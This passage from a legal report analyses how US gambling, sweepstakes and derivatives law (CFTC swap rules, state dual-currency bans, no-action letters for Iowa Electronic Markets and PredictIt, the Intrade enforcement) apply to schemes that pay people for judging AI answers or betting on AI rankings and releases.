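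The case is harder when participants bet with an endowment, a sum of money that economists sometimes give them as part of an experiment. Suppose a participant receives $10, bets $4 that an AI answer is correct, and loses. The participant leaves with $6, which could be described as a $4 loss or as $6 in earnings.

The legal answer probably depends on when the $10 became the participant's property, which lawyers call vesting. If the participant could have left with the $10 before betting, the $4 they risked was their own. If the experimenter had promised only to pay the final balance, the participant never owned the $4. The second arrangement is scheme B in different words, because it pays $14 for a correct prediction and $6 for an incorrect one. Since both arrangements pay the same amounts and nobody can leave poorer than they arrived, a judge who cared more about substance than wording might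 treat them alike.

In a 2010 commentary, Bell pointed out a dilemma in a proposal for prediction markets on crime rates. Under the proposal, participants would receive an endowment large enough that they could not lose money overall. If the endowment vested at once, people could take it and never trade. If they had to trade first, a disgruntled participant could claim that their time and effort counted as payment. Bell thought the proposal's other idea, combining pretend money with real prizes, was even less likely to avoid gambling law, because participants would still receive something valuable for picking correctly.

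A university experiment can reduce the second problem by paying people for attending. A platform that runs for months has a further problem, because someone who bets $50 of winnings that they could have withdrawn looks much like any other gambler. Bell calls this "a rather nice legal question" and thinks courts shouldn't find gambling where no player can finish with a loss. He still suggests that a nervous company forbid players from betting their winnings.

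### Staff markets paid for by the employer

For scheme D, an internal market where employees trade on questions about their company's work, Bell combines these ideas into rules. The company provides the starting money, bars employees from adding their own, and limits their right to cash out. A company that offers only recognition needs none of these rules, because there is no prize.

As part of a plan to avoid gambling law, Bell also recommends making participation compulsory. An employee who has to trade as a condition of the job isn't volunteering time in the hope of winning a prize. However, compulsory trading looks much more like work, which matters for the minimum wage.

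Keeping the market confidential offers no legal defense, since private betting can still count as gambling, but it makes prosecution less likely. Bell notes that prosecutors tolerate office pools on college basketball.

Bell hoped to extend the model well beyond employees. A company would first run a market for its own staff. It would then admit selected contractors and pay each a small fee for the information in their trades, perhaps a penny per trade for up to 100 trades a day, with valuable prizes for the most accurate. Finally, it would admit any internet user who clicked to accept a contractor agreement. An AI company could adapt this for raters with little change, but a court might see a contract that pays at most a dollar a day as a way around gambling law rather than real work.

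### Play money with a redeemable twin

Play money usually avoids gambling law if it has no cash value, but it gives people less reason to care about the result. Manifold, a forecasting website where users bet a play currency called mana, tried several ways to solve this problem. An early scheme let users turn their mana into donations to charity, so mana had real value but users couldn't keep the proceeds.

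Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 5/13/24* (2024) reported that Manifold would add real prizes through a "sweepstakes loophole" that online casinos already used. A customer buys play-only coins and receives a second kind of coin as a supposedly free bonus. The customer can bet the second kind and redeem winnings for cash. Operators also offer a free way to get the second kind, and argue that there is no consideration because nobody has to buy anything.

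Manifold called its second currency sweepcash. Every market still ran on mana, and selected markets also had a separate version that used sweepcash. Manifold required participants to give their legal name, date of birth, phone number and address, according to its *Sweepstakes FAQ*. Residents of New York and Florida could not win and withdraw more than $5,000 per market, presumably because of the registration threshold in those states.

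The trial ended in March 2025. Manifold kept open only the sweepstakes markets due to close before March 3 and gave users until March 28 to withdraw or donate balances of at least $25. The mana markets continued.

Manifold shut down its sweepstakes mainly for commercial reasons. It told its investors that fewer people had used the sweepstakes than it expected, that the second currency made the site confusing, and that measures of new-user conversion and site activity rose after the shutdown. It also said that looser federal regulation had removed much of the advantage of sweepstakes and left Kalshi better placed. It planned to earn money from businesses instead, partly by hosting sponsored forecasting tournaments, and to become the leading platform for AI forecasting. In this report's terms, it moved from a disguised version of scheme C to play money and scheme E.

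### The bans of 2025 and 2026

State legislatures soon began to close the loophole. Montana, Connecticut, New Jersey, California and New York passed laws in 2025. *Sweepstakes Casino Laws in 2026* (Reid, Schaller and Nelson, 2026) lists six states that followed: Indiana, Iowa, Louisiana, Maine, Oklahoma and Tennessee.

Montana's law defines online casinos unusually broadly. Sweepsy's *Officially Signed Montana Sweeps Ban Bill Sets ‘Dangerous Precedent,’ SPGA Says* quotes the definition, which includes sites that take bets and make payouts in "any form of currency". esports.gg's *Montana bans sweepstakes casinos* describes the penalties as among the heaviest. New York's law appears in the New York State Senate's *Prohibition of online sweepstakes games and revenue from illegal markets* (2025).

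| State | What the law targets | Penalties for operators | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montana | Online casinos, including sites that take bets and pay out in any currency | Up to 10 years in prison and $50,000 | Sweepsy; esports.gg |
| New Jersey | Promotional contests or games with prizes that people can pay to enter | Up to $100,000, then $250,000 for repeat offenses; each day counts separately | New Jersey State Library |
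| California | Dual-currency games that simulate gambling and award cash | $1,000 to $25,000, up to a year in jail, or both | GovBuddy |
| New York | Dual-currency games that simulate casino-style gaming | $10,000 to $100,000 per violation | New York State Senate |
| Indiana | Dual- or multi-currency games that simulate lotteries or casino-style gaming | Civil penalty of up to $100,000 | Reid and colleagues |
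| Louisiana | Dual-currency online sweepstakes games | Up to $100,000 and five years in prison | Reid and colleagues |
| Maine | Dual-currency games that simulate casino-style gaming | $10,000 to $100,000 and loss of any gaming license | Reid and colleagues |
| Oklahoma | Dual-currency systems with currency exchangeable for cash prizes | Felony; $500 to $2,000 and possible jail time | Reid and colleagues |

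Of the other three states, Iowa lets its regulator seek injunctions and order unlicensed sweepstakes to stop, while Tennessee treats them as a violation of its consumer protection law. Connecticut, according to Reed Smith's *New York enacts law prohibiting sweepstakes casinos*, prohibits sweepstakes that use simulated gambling devices or that facilitate unlicensed online casino games or sports betting.

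A state can act without passing a new law. Sweepsy's *Bill & Law Tracker* reports that in November 2026 Maryland's regulator used existing law to order two operators to stop, and that Arkansas sued companies related to VGW, a sweepstakes casino operator, for unlawful gambling and deceptive practices. Louisiana's governor had vetoed an earlier ban because the activity was already illegal there, according to DLA Piper's *States prohibit dual-currency game models* (2026).

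**Would these laws apply to a forecasting site?** A site that revived Manifold's sweepcash would clearly have two currencies and cash prizes. In California, New York, Indiana and Maine, the dispute would be over whether its markets simulate gambling or casino games. A question about which model will lead a ranking looks nothing like a slot machine, but a yes-or-no bet at changing odds looks a lot like a sportsbook bet, and California and New York both list sports wagering as an example of simulated gambling. A site limited to AI questions would have a reasonable defense, but a much weaker one if it also offered bets on basketball.

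That defense wouldn't work in New Jersey, where a sweepstakes doesn't have to resemble a casino game. The site would have to argue that its markets weren't promotional, that they were contests of skill, or that they met the free-entry conditions. The free-entry argument would fail if the site sold tokens that could only be used to enter the markets.

Read literally, Montana's phrase "any form of currency" could cover a site that pays out only in play money. The official title of the Montana Legislature's *An Act Generally Revising Gambling Laws* (2025) mentions an exception only for online casinos that allow no currency of any kind. The site's operator could argue that a forecasting market isn't a casino, and prosecutors may have little interest in bets that nobody can cash out.

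Scheme B and free tournaments paid in dollars are much safer because they have no second currency and participants buy nothing. A rating platform would face legal trouble if it sold access credits, added "free" reward points to each purchase, and let raters bet the points for cash. California, New York and several other states also penalize companies that support a banned game, including payment processors and platform providers, although California penalizes them only if they act knowingly and willfully.

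### The safe harbor that researchers wanted

Economists had asked for a simpler solution long before Manifold's trial. Brookings' *When Gambling Is Good* describes a plan to give small nonprofit markets a safe harbor, meaning protection from enforcement if they meet set conditions. More than 20 researchers endorsed the plan, including the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow, Daniel Kahneman, Thomas Schelling and Vernon Smith. The CFTC could provide the safe harbor through a no-action letter, in which its staff say they will not recommend enforcement.

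By 2008, the plan covered research institutions, government agencies, and companies running internal markets for their employees or contractors. Each participant could deposit a modest sum, perhaps $2,000 a year. The economists also wanted Congress to specify that a no-action letter would override state and federal gambling laws. An AI company could then have let its contract raters bet small amounts of their own money.

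Bell proposed a similar exemption for company markets as the lightest of three levels of regulation. Public markets run by tax-exempt organizations would also qualify, as long as they didn't offer significant opportunities to hedge financial risks.

In 2008 the CFTC asked the public whether some event contracts belonged on markets regulated "perhaps less stringently" than licensed exchanges (quoted in Midas Oracle's *Will the CFTC allow FOR-PROFIT prediction exchanges to deal with event markets?*). The request didn't quickly lead to the rule its supporters wanted. In December 2012, Bell was still urging the CFTC to adopt the policies he and others had recommended in 2008 (quoted in Blackman, 2012, *My co-author Tom Bell offers two proposals to protect prediction markets*).

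### What the sponsor gives up

Removing the stake from a scoring rule makes each judgment more expensive for the sponsor. Under the earlier example rule, 10,000 judgments from raters who are 80% confident would cost about $84,000 without stakes and $4,000 with an $8 stake on each. Removing the stake also lets a rater who types 50% every time without reading anything make money instead of losing it.

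The sponsor can save money by paying a tenth as much. But then a rater who believes the probability is 80% and reports 70% loses only one cent on average, so raters have very little reason to spend another five minutes checking.

The effect of bigger payments is less certain. The bonuses in the rater trials described earlier made little clear difference to accuracy overall. Forecasts can also be good when stakes are small. On the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small-stakes exchange run by academics, prices in the last week before the 1988 to 2000 presidential elections missed the vote shares by an average of 1.5 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for the final Gallup polls. But those traders risked their own money, so the result is better evidence for small stakes than for free entry.

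Tournaments keep costs down by fixing the total prize, but a single prize can reward forecasts that entrants don't believe. Suppose 100 people compete for $1,000 on one question and all believe the answer is 80% likely to be yes. If everyone says 80%, they tie and get $10 each. If one person says 100%, they have an 80% chance of winning the whole prize, worth $800 on average. If everyone then moves to 100%, one person does better by saying 99%, which wins the whole prize in the 20% of cases where the answer is no. Entrants do best by differing from the crowd, so the sponsor can no longer assume that their forecasts match their beliefs.

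Dividing the prize according to accuracy, as Metaculus usually does, reduces this problem. Another solution is to draw the winner at random, with odds that depend on accuracy. In a contest with 100 entrants, each starts with a 1-in-100 chance, which rises or falls depending on how their score compares with the average of the others. Entrants then have the best chance of winning if they forecast honestly. But the registration rules in New York and Florida apply to random draws, so a company using one to promote a chatbot there would have to register it if the prizes totaled more than $5,000.

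## When is such a bet a derivative that only a licensed exchange may offer?

A scheme without a stake usually falls outside gambling law, but derivatives law may still apply. The federal definition of a swap, a type of derivative, doesn't mention a stake. Members of the public may enter into swaps only on an exchange licensed by the CFTC. A sponsor who pays raters for accurate predictions therefore needs a separate reason why the payments aren't swaps.

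The definition comes from the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after a financial crisis made worse by privately traded derivatives. These included credit default swaps, which pay the buyer if a borrower fails to repay a debt, even if the buyer never lent the borrower anything. Congress wanted the definition to cover such contracts and any variants bankers later invented. Gensler (2012), then chairman of the CFTC, called it "very detailed" in *Statement of Support*. It is also broad, and the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* reports that prediction markets and state gaming authorities are fighting in court over whether it covers event contracts.

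### The words of the definition

The definition has six parts, and a contract that fits any of them is a swap unless an exclusion applies. For bets on AI, the second part matters most. It covers any agreement, contract or transaction that provides for a payment "dependent on the occurrence, nonoccurrence, or the extent of the occurrence of an event ...".

The requirement that there be an agreement excludes very little. A rater who clicks to accept a platform's terms has made an agreement, and a forecaster who enters a free contest for an advertised prize probably has too.

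A single payment in one direction is enough. As in gambling law, crypto tokens that the holder can sell probably count as payment, and play money with no cash value probably doesn't.

The payment must depend on whether something happens or how far it happens. The words about "extent" cover a contract that pays more as a benchmark score rises. The scoring rule described earlier also fits, because a rater who reports 80% earns $6 more if the AI answer is correct than if it isn't. (A report of 50% pays the same either way, but the agreement still provides for payments that vary.)

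The statute doesn't define "event". A sponsor might argue, as it could under New York's gambling law, that a finished answer isn't a future event. *Federal Preemption in Sports Prediction Market Litigation* describes a court that consulted five dictionaries and decided that an event is a happening "of some significance" that "took place or will take place". That definition covers past happenings, so the sponsor's argument would fail. But the court also held that the outcome of a game isn't significant enough to be an event, and the correctness of one chatbot reply might not be either. The article criticizes the ruling for giving little idea of what else would count as an event.

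The last requirement is the potential consequence. The event must be one that could affect somebody's finances apart from the bet itself, because every bet would meet the requirement if the bettor's own gain or loss counted. The word "potential" suggests that the effect doesn't have to be certain, and the statute sets no minimum size for it.

### A release date, a ranking and a single answer

A bet on a model's release date meets the requirement most easily. A launch is a commercial act, and the date affects the developer's sales, its rivals and the companies that build products on its models. One of those companies could use the bet to insure against a delay.

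A change in the Arena ranking has real financial effects, but they are less direct. No one automatically gains or loses revenue when the order changes. The effects come later, when customers switch models or investors revise their opinion of a company.

Whether a single answer has a potential commercial consequence depends largely on its subject. A wrong answer about a drug dose could lead to an injury and a lawsuit, while one about the plot of a novel probably costs nobody anything. But the sponsor is paying for the verdict, so even if no single answer matters much, a court could find a potential commercial consequence in the sponsor's need to know whether its product works.

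The table gives predictions under two readings. Under the broad reading, any plausible economic effect is enough, while the narrow reading requires the event to have financial importance of its own.

| Event | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| A company releases a model by a set date | Meets the definition | Probably meets it |
| A model leads a public ranking | Meets the definition | Uncertain |
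| An answer about a drug dose is correct | Probably meets it | Probably doesn't |
| An answer about a novel's plot is correct | Uncertain | Doesn't |

Regulators could also use the first part of the definition, which covers options based on the value of many things, including indices and "quantitative measures", and doesn't mention consequences. An Arena score is a quantitative measure. A contract that costs 30 cents and pays $1 if a model's score passes a set level works much like an option, since the buyer pays now for a payoff that depends on a number later. In a March notice asking for views on prediction markets, the CFTC (2026) said event contracts can fall within more than one part of the definition. A court might still read "quantitative measures" narrowly, because the words around it are about rates, securities and other financial interests. The first part also fits scored rating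 (scheme B) poorly, because raters pay nothing for the chance of a bonus.

### Why a bonus or prize could count

The second part, read literally, covers much more than bets. Suppose an AI company promises its raters $100 each if its next model leads Arena on launch day. The raters risk nothing and may not have predicted anything, but the company has agreed to a payment that depends on an event with commercial consequences.

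The same reading would cover scored rating whenever the answers have economic importance. It would also cover a free forecasting tournament (scheme E) with questions about release dates or company revenues, and a staff market (scheme D) that pays cash for correct forecasts about the company's own projects.

Plenty of ordinary arrangements would be swaps too, such as a salesperson's bonus for winning a contract, a lawyer's share of the damages if the client wins, or a manufacturer's promise of a refund if a machine breaks. Most of the people involved would then be breaking federal law by making these deals outside a licensed exchange. No regulator reads the statute this way, mostly because of guidance that two agencies issued in 2012.

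### The 2012 guidance and the exclusions

The CFTC wrote the guidance with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stocks and bonds. According to a CFTC fact sheet, certain insurance products, consumer and commercial agreements, and loan participations are not swaps. The guidance's examples of customary arrangements include employment contracts and agreements by individuals to provide personal services.

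For commercial arrangements it doesn't list, the guidance gives three features to consider: the payment obligations can't be separated from the rest of the agreement, nobody trades the agreement on an organized market or privately, and the parties have an independent business purpose other than speculating, hedging or investing.

**Scored rating** fits this guidance well. The rater supplies judgments the sponsor wants, and the bonus depends on how good they are. The rater cannot sell the bonus to a third party. An employee can point to the guidance's example of employment contracts, and a contractor to its example of personal services. The fit is worse if the bonus has nothing to do with the work. For example, if a rater who checks medical answers also gets $50 for guessing next month's top model, the $50 offer looks like a separate contract attached to the job.

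**Staked rating** (scheme A) is harder to defend. The earlier comparison with a contractor's forfeited deposit is plausible if the stake is small compared with the rater's fee. The comparison is much less plausible if anyone can stake tokens on an answer without doing any work, or if most of a rater's income comes from other raters' losses, because those participants are speculating and the guidance doesn't protect that.

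**Tournaments** are somewhere in between. Nobody trades anything, and a sponsor who wants forecasts for planning has an independent purpose. But the promise of a prize is nearly the whole agreement, not part of a larger one. A regulator would be unlikely to object because prize contests are so familiar, but they aren't among the guidance's examples.

**Staff markets** may not count as customary arrangements, even though employment is the clearest example of one. Employees in these markets trade contracts with each other, and those trades are easy to separate from their jobs. A company can avoid the problem by using play money, or by asking employees for probabilities and paying for accuracy under their employment contracts.

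A **public market** (scheme C) has none of the features that the guidance protects.

This guidance is the CFTC's interpretation, and a judge could disagree with it. Since 2024, federal courts have not had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Even so, the CFTC is unlikely to sue a company for relying on the agency's own guidance.

The statute itself excludes some transactions from the definition of a swap, but few of these exclusions help a private sponsor. It excludes sales of physical goods for later delivery and many securities transactions. It also excludes contracts to which the federal government is a party, so a federal agency could pay the public for forecasts about AI without creating a swap. Futures contracts are excluded too, but the public must also trade those on a licensed exchange.

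The SEC, rather than the CFTC, regulates "security-based swaps". A contract is a security-based swap if it depends on an event that relates to a single company that has issued securities and directly affects that company's finances. A bet on when a listed company will release its main AI model could meet that test. The public may trade security-based swaps only on a national securities exchange, so a CFTC license wouldn't be enough.

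In June 2026, the CFTC and SEC asked in their *Joint Request for Comment on Further Definition of “Swap” and “Security-Based Swap”* (2026) how to draw clearer lines for products that may interest both agencies. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *The CFTC Proposes Rules in Connection With the Special Rule* (2026), the agencies acknowledged that market participants are asking which category certain event contracts belong to.

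### Who has to use an exchange?

If no exclusion applies, the swap must trade on a designated contract market unless the parties are "eligible contract participants", as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains. A designated contract market is an exchange licensed by the CFTC and open to the general public. Eligible contract participants are people and organizations that Congress considered able to look after themselves, including banks, insurers and companies with more than $10 million in assets. To qualify, an individual generally needs more than $10 million in discretionary investments, or more than $5 million if the swap is to manage a risk the person already has.

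Both parties have to be eligible for the exception to apply, and although a large AI company easily qualifies, almost no rater does. An appeal brief reprinted in the *2026 Membership Book* (2026), which includes court filings from the dispute over prediction markets, describes the exception as covering deals in which both sides are "banks, major corporations, or the like".

Two eligible companies can bet with each other without using a public exchange. They could agree privately that one will pay the other $1 million if a certain model is late, although reporting and other rules for swaps would still apply. They could also use a swap execution facility, a trading platform that the law firm Cahill (2026) says could offer event contracts limited to eligible participants. An AI company could use either route to hedge against a rival's launch, but it couldn't invite its customers to join in.

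The Act makes it unlawful for an ineligible person to enter into a swap anywhere but on a designated contract market. Taken literally, this means the rater is the one who breaks the rule. The sponsor may also be liable, either for running an unregistered facility for trading or processing swaps, which the Act also forbids, or for helping the rater violate the Act.

An exchange license would be a poor fit for a rating company. The company would have to run a regulated exchange, with market surveillance and financial safeguards, and list contracts for other people to trade. To get 10,000 answers checked, it might need 10,000 contracts, most with only one or two traders. A license better suits a market in AI rankings, where thousands of people want to bet on the same event.

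### When a party controls the outcome

A related definition in the statute covers "excluded commodities", which are among the things a derivative can be based on. One kind is an occurrence or contingency that is associated with a financial, commercial or economic consequence and is "beyond the control of the parties" to the contract. The condition about control matters when developers or raters bet on their own work.

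If OpenAI bet a customer $1,000 that its next model would be out by June, the date wouldn't be beyond the control of the parties, because OpenAI decides when to release its models. The date would be beyond their control if two outsiders made the same bet.

Raters can control outcomes too. If one reviewer's verdict settles a bet and that reviewer has staked money on it, a party to the bet controls the result completely. On a panel of five, each reviewer has influence but not full control. If each of the other four independently reaches the right verdict 80% of the time, they split evenly in about 15% of cases, and the fifth reviewer's vote decides the result only in those cases. A single voter on Arena has almost no influence. The statute doesn't specify how much influence amounts to control, but the ordinary meaning of the word suggests that one vote among many is not enough.

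The sponsor of a staked-rating scheme may have more control over the outcome than any rater, because it often owns the model, chooses the questions, appoints the reviewers and writes their instructions. Nobody can control the outcome if the model's answer is already finished and is graded against an existing answer key, but the sponsor can if the grading is done by a panel that it hires and can overrule.

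A party's control over the outcome of a bet probably doesn't take the bet outside derivatives law, because the part of the swap definition about events doesn't contain the control condition. A bet can therefore involve no excluded commodity and still be a swap that the public may trade only on an exchange. Control mainly affects whether the Special Rule applies, since the CFTC's power under that rule to block certain event contracts covers only contracts in excluded commodities. The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) proposes how the agency would use that power.

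In its March notice, part of which appears in the *2026 Membership Book*, the CFTC said that the events underlying such contracts are typically excluded commodities. It asked whether any are not and, if so, whether that should matter for regulation.

A party's control over the outcome may indirectly help a sponsor, because the more a payment rewards or penalizes a party's own work, the more it looks like a customary commercial arrangement. When a developer promises a customer a refund if a model arrives late, the payment depends on the developer's own performance, as in any contract with a penalty for delay. A bonus for careful rating depends on what the rater does. This supports paying raters for the quality of their assessments, but not letting them bet on an event that they merely happen to control.

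### Two readings of "consequence"

Tribal organizations that want a narrow definition sent letters in response to the agencies' joint request. Their immediate concern is sports, but their argument would also affect AI bets. ITOGC (2026), a tribal gaming regulator, argues that a game's side effects on businesses such as hotels and media companies do not give it the necessary economic consequence.

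ITOGC also accuses the CFTC of misreading "excluded commodity" to bring sports betting within its powers, and warns that derivatives exchanges will function as online gambling platforms. CNIGA (2026), an association of California tribes that run casinos, says the CFTC's reading infringes tribal sovereignty and threatens the gaming revenue that pays for tribal governments.

A brief opposing Kalshi, reprinted in the *2026 Membership Book*, argues that if a bet on a game is a swap, every sports bet by a member of the public must take place on a CFTC exchange and all state-licensed sportsbooks are illegal. It quotes the CFTC's earlier statement that state regulators with "particular expertise" oversee gambling. It also argues that Congress would surely have said so if it had meant to abolish state-licensed sports betting.

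The broad reading is the plainer reading of the text. The statute requires only an association with a potential consequence, and hotel bookings and broadcasting income are economic by any normal standard. The Special Rule also lists "gaming" among the subjects of contracts that the CFTC may block. According to a May 2025 court filing in the *2026 Membership Book*, Congress would have had no reason to include gaming if contracts on games could never be swaps. This argument is good but not conclusive, because the Special Rule covers other contracts in excluded commodities as well as swaps, and its mention of gaming could refer to those.

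Both sides have money at stake, since tribes depend on casinos and Kalshi needs federal law to apply to its contracts. A company that pays raters has different interests from either. The narrow reading would exempt most bets on single answers from the exchange requirement, although state gambling law would still apply to those that require a stake. The operator of a public market in AI rankings would prefer the broad reading, because federal regulation may offer it protection.

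A ranking is also a harder case than a release date under the narrow reading. Arena's results come from a contest judged by votes, and most of the commercial effects depend on how customers and investors react. If ticket sales and hotel bookings don't make a basketball game an economic event, new subscriptions may not make a leaderboard one either. The best counterargument is that the leaderboard compares commercial products, so customers use it to decide what to buy.

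### The October 2026 measures

On October 9, 2026, the CFTC responded to the argument about sportsbooks with two measures. One would write event contracts into the definition of a swap, and the other removes casino games and sportsbook wagers from it. If both stand, treating event contracts as swaps would no longer imply that every sportsbook is illegal.

The proposed measure on event contracts will have no legal force unless the CFTC adopts a final version. VitalLaw's *CFTC* (2026) reports that the proposal covers certain contracts on sports, politics, culture and the weather. Contracts on AI rankings aren't listed, but they would be hard to distinguish from contracts on cultural events, and their commercial importance is easier to show. The CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, said event contracts are "squarely within the CFTC's regulatory remit".

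According to The Stochastic Parrot's *Two CFTC Swap Rules* (2026), an AI-written analysis, the proposal estimates event-contract trading at about $1.5 billion a month, including $1.2 billion on sports, $11 million on politics and $4 million on weather. The article reports that the CFTC thinks some event contracts may be futures instead of swaps. This would make little practical difference to the public, who can trade either one only on a licensed exchange.

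The exclusion for gambling is an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. According to *CFTC Swap Carve-Out for Licensed Sportsbooks Takes Effect* (Tupikova, 2026), it came into force on October 19, when the Federal Register published both measures. The public had 30 days to comment on each, until November 18.

VitalLaw summarizes the CFTC's reasons for treating gambling differently. A casino or bookmaker deals with each customer separately and sets prices that the customer must accept. Customers don't normally trade their bets, and no clearing house guarantees payment. States and tribes have long regulated these products, nobody in the derivatives industry calls them swaps, and the CFTC sees no sign that Congress meant the term to cover them.

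Much of this describes staked rating. The sponsor sets the payoffs, each rater accepts or declines them, and nobody can resell a stake or ask a clearing house to guarantee it. A sponsor might therefore hope to use the exclusion.

An AI company almost certainly can't use the exclusion, because it also depends on who offers the bet. Under what the CFTC calls the Provider Test, a state or tribal gaming authority must supervise the provider, and state or tribal law must regulate the transaction as gaming. The Stochastic Parrot reports that the rule requires a state or tribal license, and that the product must not be traded among multiple parties or open to individual negotiation. Staked rating might meet the product condition, at least where each rater bets only against the sponsor, but an AI company without a gaming license still doesn't qualify.

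A public market in AI rankings would fail both, since its customers trade with each other at prices they set themselves.

In theory, the sponsor could apply for a gaming license, but it would have to persuade the regulator in each state where it had raters to approve wagers on chatbot answers. It would also have to give up the argument that judging AI answers is skilled work and not gambling, which is its main defense in states where it has no license.

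A bet that doesn't qualify for the exclusion isn't necessarily a swap. Its sponsor can still argue that the statute never covered the scheme, and that the CFTC's reasons about trading, pricing and clearing apply to it too. But the CFTC chose not to rely on those reasons alone. VitalLaw notes that the rule depends on who supervises the provider and whether an organized exchange offers the transaction, not on the transaction's economic reality. Two companies could therefore offer the same bet on the same AI model at the same odds, and only the one with a gaming license could be sure that the bet wasn't a swap.

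## What happened to prediction markets that ran without a licence?

The CFTC has fined two prediction-market businesses that took bets from the American public without an exchange licence, while its staff let two academic markets operate under no-action letters. None of these cases depended on a bet about AI, but they are the best guide to how the agency might treat a small, unlicensed market in AI outputs or results.

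| Market | CFTC action | Limit per person in each contract | Sanction | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa Electronic Markets | No-action letters, 1992 and 1993 | $500 | None | Open |
| TradeSports and Intrade | Settlement, 2005; lawsuit, 2012 | None set by the CFTC | $150,000, then $3 million | Stopped trading in 2013 |
| PredictIt | No-action letter, 2014; withdrawal, 2022; new terms, 2025 | $850, raised to $3,500 | Instruction to close, which a court blocked | Open |
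| Polymarket | Settlement, 2022 | None set by the CFTC | $1.4 million | Back in the US with a licensed exchange |

### The Iowa Electronic Markets

Faculty at the University of Iowa built a small exchange to test whether traders could predict elections better than opinion polls. Traders used their own money to buy shares in candidates, which paid out according to each candidate's share of the vote. The university first ran its US markets only in Iowa, where the state attorney general's office had given assurances that they were legal. For the 1992 presidential election it wanted to admit traders from across the country, so economics professor George Neumann wrote to the CFTC.

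The CFTC's staff replied that they would not recommend enforcement. Fewer than 1,000 people would take part, mostly students and faculty at about 20 universities. Participants could invest no more than $500 and typically invested $25 or less. The four professors in charge took no pay, charged no commissions and did not advertise.

A second letter in 1993 replaced the first. It allowed up to 2,000 traders in each election market and added contracts on economic indicators, which only academics could trade. The staff took no position on contracts about companies' earnings per share and referred that question to the SEC, according to the official history in the CFTC's June 2026 proposal. The staff might do the same with a research market on when a listed AI company will release its next model.

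The CFTC's staff never decided whether the Iowa contracts were derivatives. In its *Concept Release on the Appropriate Regulatory Treatment of Event Contracts*, the CFTC described the 1993 letter as issued "without asserting jurisdiction".

A university lab that wanted to study bets on AI answers could copy most of the Iowa design. An AI company would struggle to do so, because the staff relied on the market's purely academic purpose and its unpaid operators. A company that buys judgments to improve its product has a commercial purpose, even if it loses money on every bet. The $500 limit wouldn't be an obstacle, since a rater who stakes $8 on an answer is far below it.

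### TradeSports and Intrade

Trade Exchange Network, an Irish company based in Dublin, ran several betting websites, including TradeSports and Intrade. Intrade's customers traded contracts with each other, and each contract paid $10 if a particular event happened and nothing if it didn't.

In 2005 the CFTC charged the company with selling Americans options on commodities outside a licensed exchange. (Congress had not yet defined a swap.) The contracts that most worried the agency were on oil, gold, currencies and interest-rate announcements. The company paid $150,000 and promised to show US customers a pop-up notice whenever they tried to trade a prohibited contract. A legal route already existed, because the CFTC had licensed its first prediction market, HedgeStreet, in 2004.

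The CFTC sued Intrade in November 2012. According to its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2012), Americans had kept trading on Intrade since 2007 without seeing any pop-up notices. The complaint's examples covered gold, currencies, US economic figures, bank failures and acts of war, but not sports, which the site also offered. Intrade had certified every year that it admitted only eligible contract participants, but it never asked its customers how wealthy they were.

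Intrade closed to US customers the same day, as WGBH's *All Bets Are Off* (2012) reported, and stopped all trading the following March.

Intrade and Trade Exchange Network argued that their contracts weren't options. Judge Royce Lamberth rejected this argument (Powell, 2015, *Event Prediction Contracts Were ‘Commodity Options’ Within CFTC Jurisdiction*). He held that a contract with a fixed payoff for "yes" and nothing for "no" is a binary option, and that contracts on the weather and economic statistics fall under the same rules as contracts on gold. Intrade had blocked Americans from 443 contracts but left more than 2,000 open to them. Its separate Irish registration didn't protect it either, because it shared officers, offices and money with Trade Exchange Network.

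In 2018 Lamberth ordered the two companies to pay $3 million, 20 times the original penalty, and cited their "brazen defiance" of the 2005 order. The companies also returned almost $250,000 to US customers, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in District of Columbia Orders “Prediction Market” Companies to Pay* (2018). The agency dropped its claim about the false certifications.

A bet that US unemployment will exceed 9% has the same structure as a bet that a model's benchmark score will exceed 90%, since both compare a published number with a threshold. The operator of an AI market should therefore expect the CFTC to see the two bets as similar. Lamberth's ruling is weaker authority than it was in 2015, because he deferred to the CFTC's reading of the law and judges no longer have to do that. But the agency needs deference less because it can also rely on the broad definition of a swap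 that Congress wrote in 2010, which was not the basis of his ruling.

### PredictIt

In 2014 Victoria University of Wellington, in New Zealand, asked for permission to run a larger version of the Iowa market for Americans. The CFTC (2014) agreed not to pursue it on the following terms:

- No contract could have more than 5,000 traders, and no trader could put more than $850 into one contract. The university had calculated that $500 in 1992 was worth $844.99 in 2014.
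- Three professors and an administrator would run the market without pay, and fees would cover only basic costs.
- Anyone could trade the political contracts, but only academics could trade the economic ones.
- Any advertisement had to disclose that the market was unregulated and experimental.

At these limits, traders could together put at most $4.25 million into one contract, compared with $1 million in an Iowa election market. The staff thought the contracts might well be swaps, but distinguished them from the election contracts that the CFTC had stopped Nadex, a licensed exchange, from offering in 2012. Nadex's contracts were much larger than those in the university's small, non-profit market.

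In August 2022 the staff withdrew the letter and told PredictIt to close its remaining contracts by February 2023. They wrote only that the university had not kept to the terms. In a replacement letter, the CFTC (2023) explained that Aristotle, a for-profit company the university had hired to check traders' ages and identities, was now running the market and paying a subsidiary of the university. The CFTC also said that PredictIt had listed many contracts outside the agreed subjects, including ones on Ebola cases, the Nobel Peace Prize and how often politicians would tweet.

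The staff also doubted that the fees covered only basic costs. PredictIt took 10% of profits and 5% of withdrawals. A trader who bought 100 shares at 60 cents and won would make a $40 profit, then pay $4 in profit fees and $4.80 to withdraw the remaining $96, for a total of 22% of the profit.

A group of traders, academics and service companies sued, though the university did not. In the Fifth Circuit's *Clarke v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2023), two of the three judges sided with them. The CFTC had argued that a no-action letter is only a prediction of what its staff will recommend, so withdrawing one changes nobody's legal position. The majority held that the letter was a licence under the statute that governs how federal agencies make decisions, because the university had requested it to get permission before investing in the market and the CFTC's own rules let the recipient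 rely on it.

The staff therefore had to explain the withdrawal and give the university a chance to correct any problems. They gave no explanation in the 2022 letter, so the majority held that the withdrawal was probably unlawful. The majority didn't accept that the 2023 letter fixed this, partly because the staff had sent it after the oral argument and in violation of the court's temporary order.

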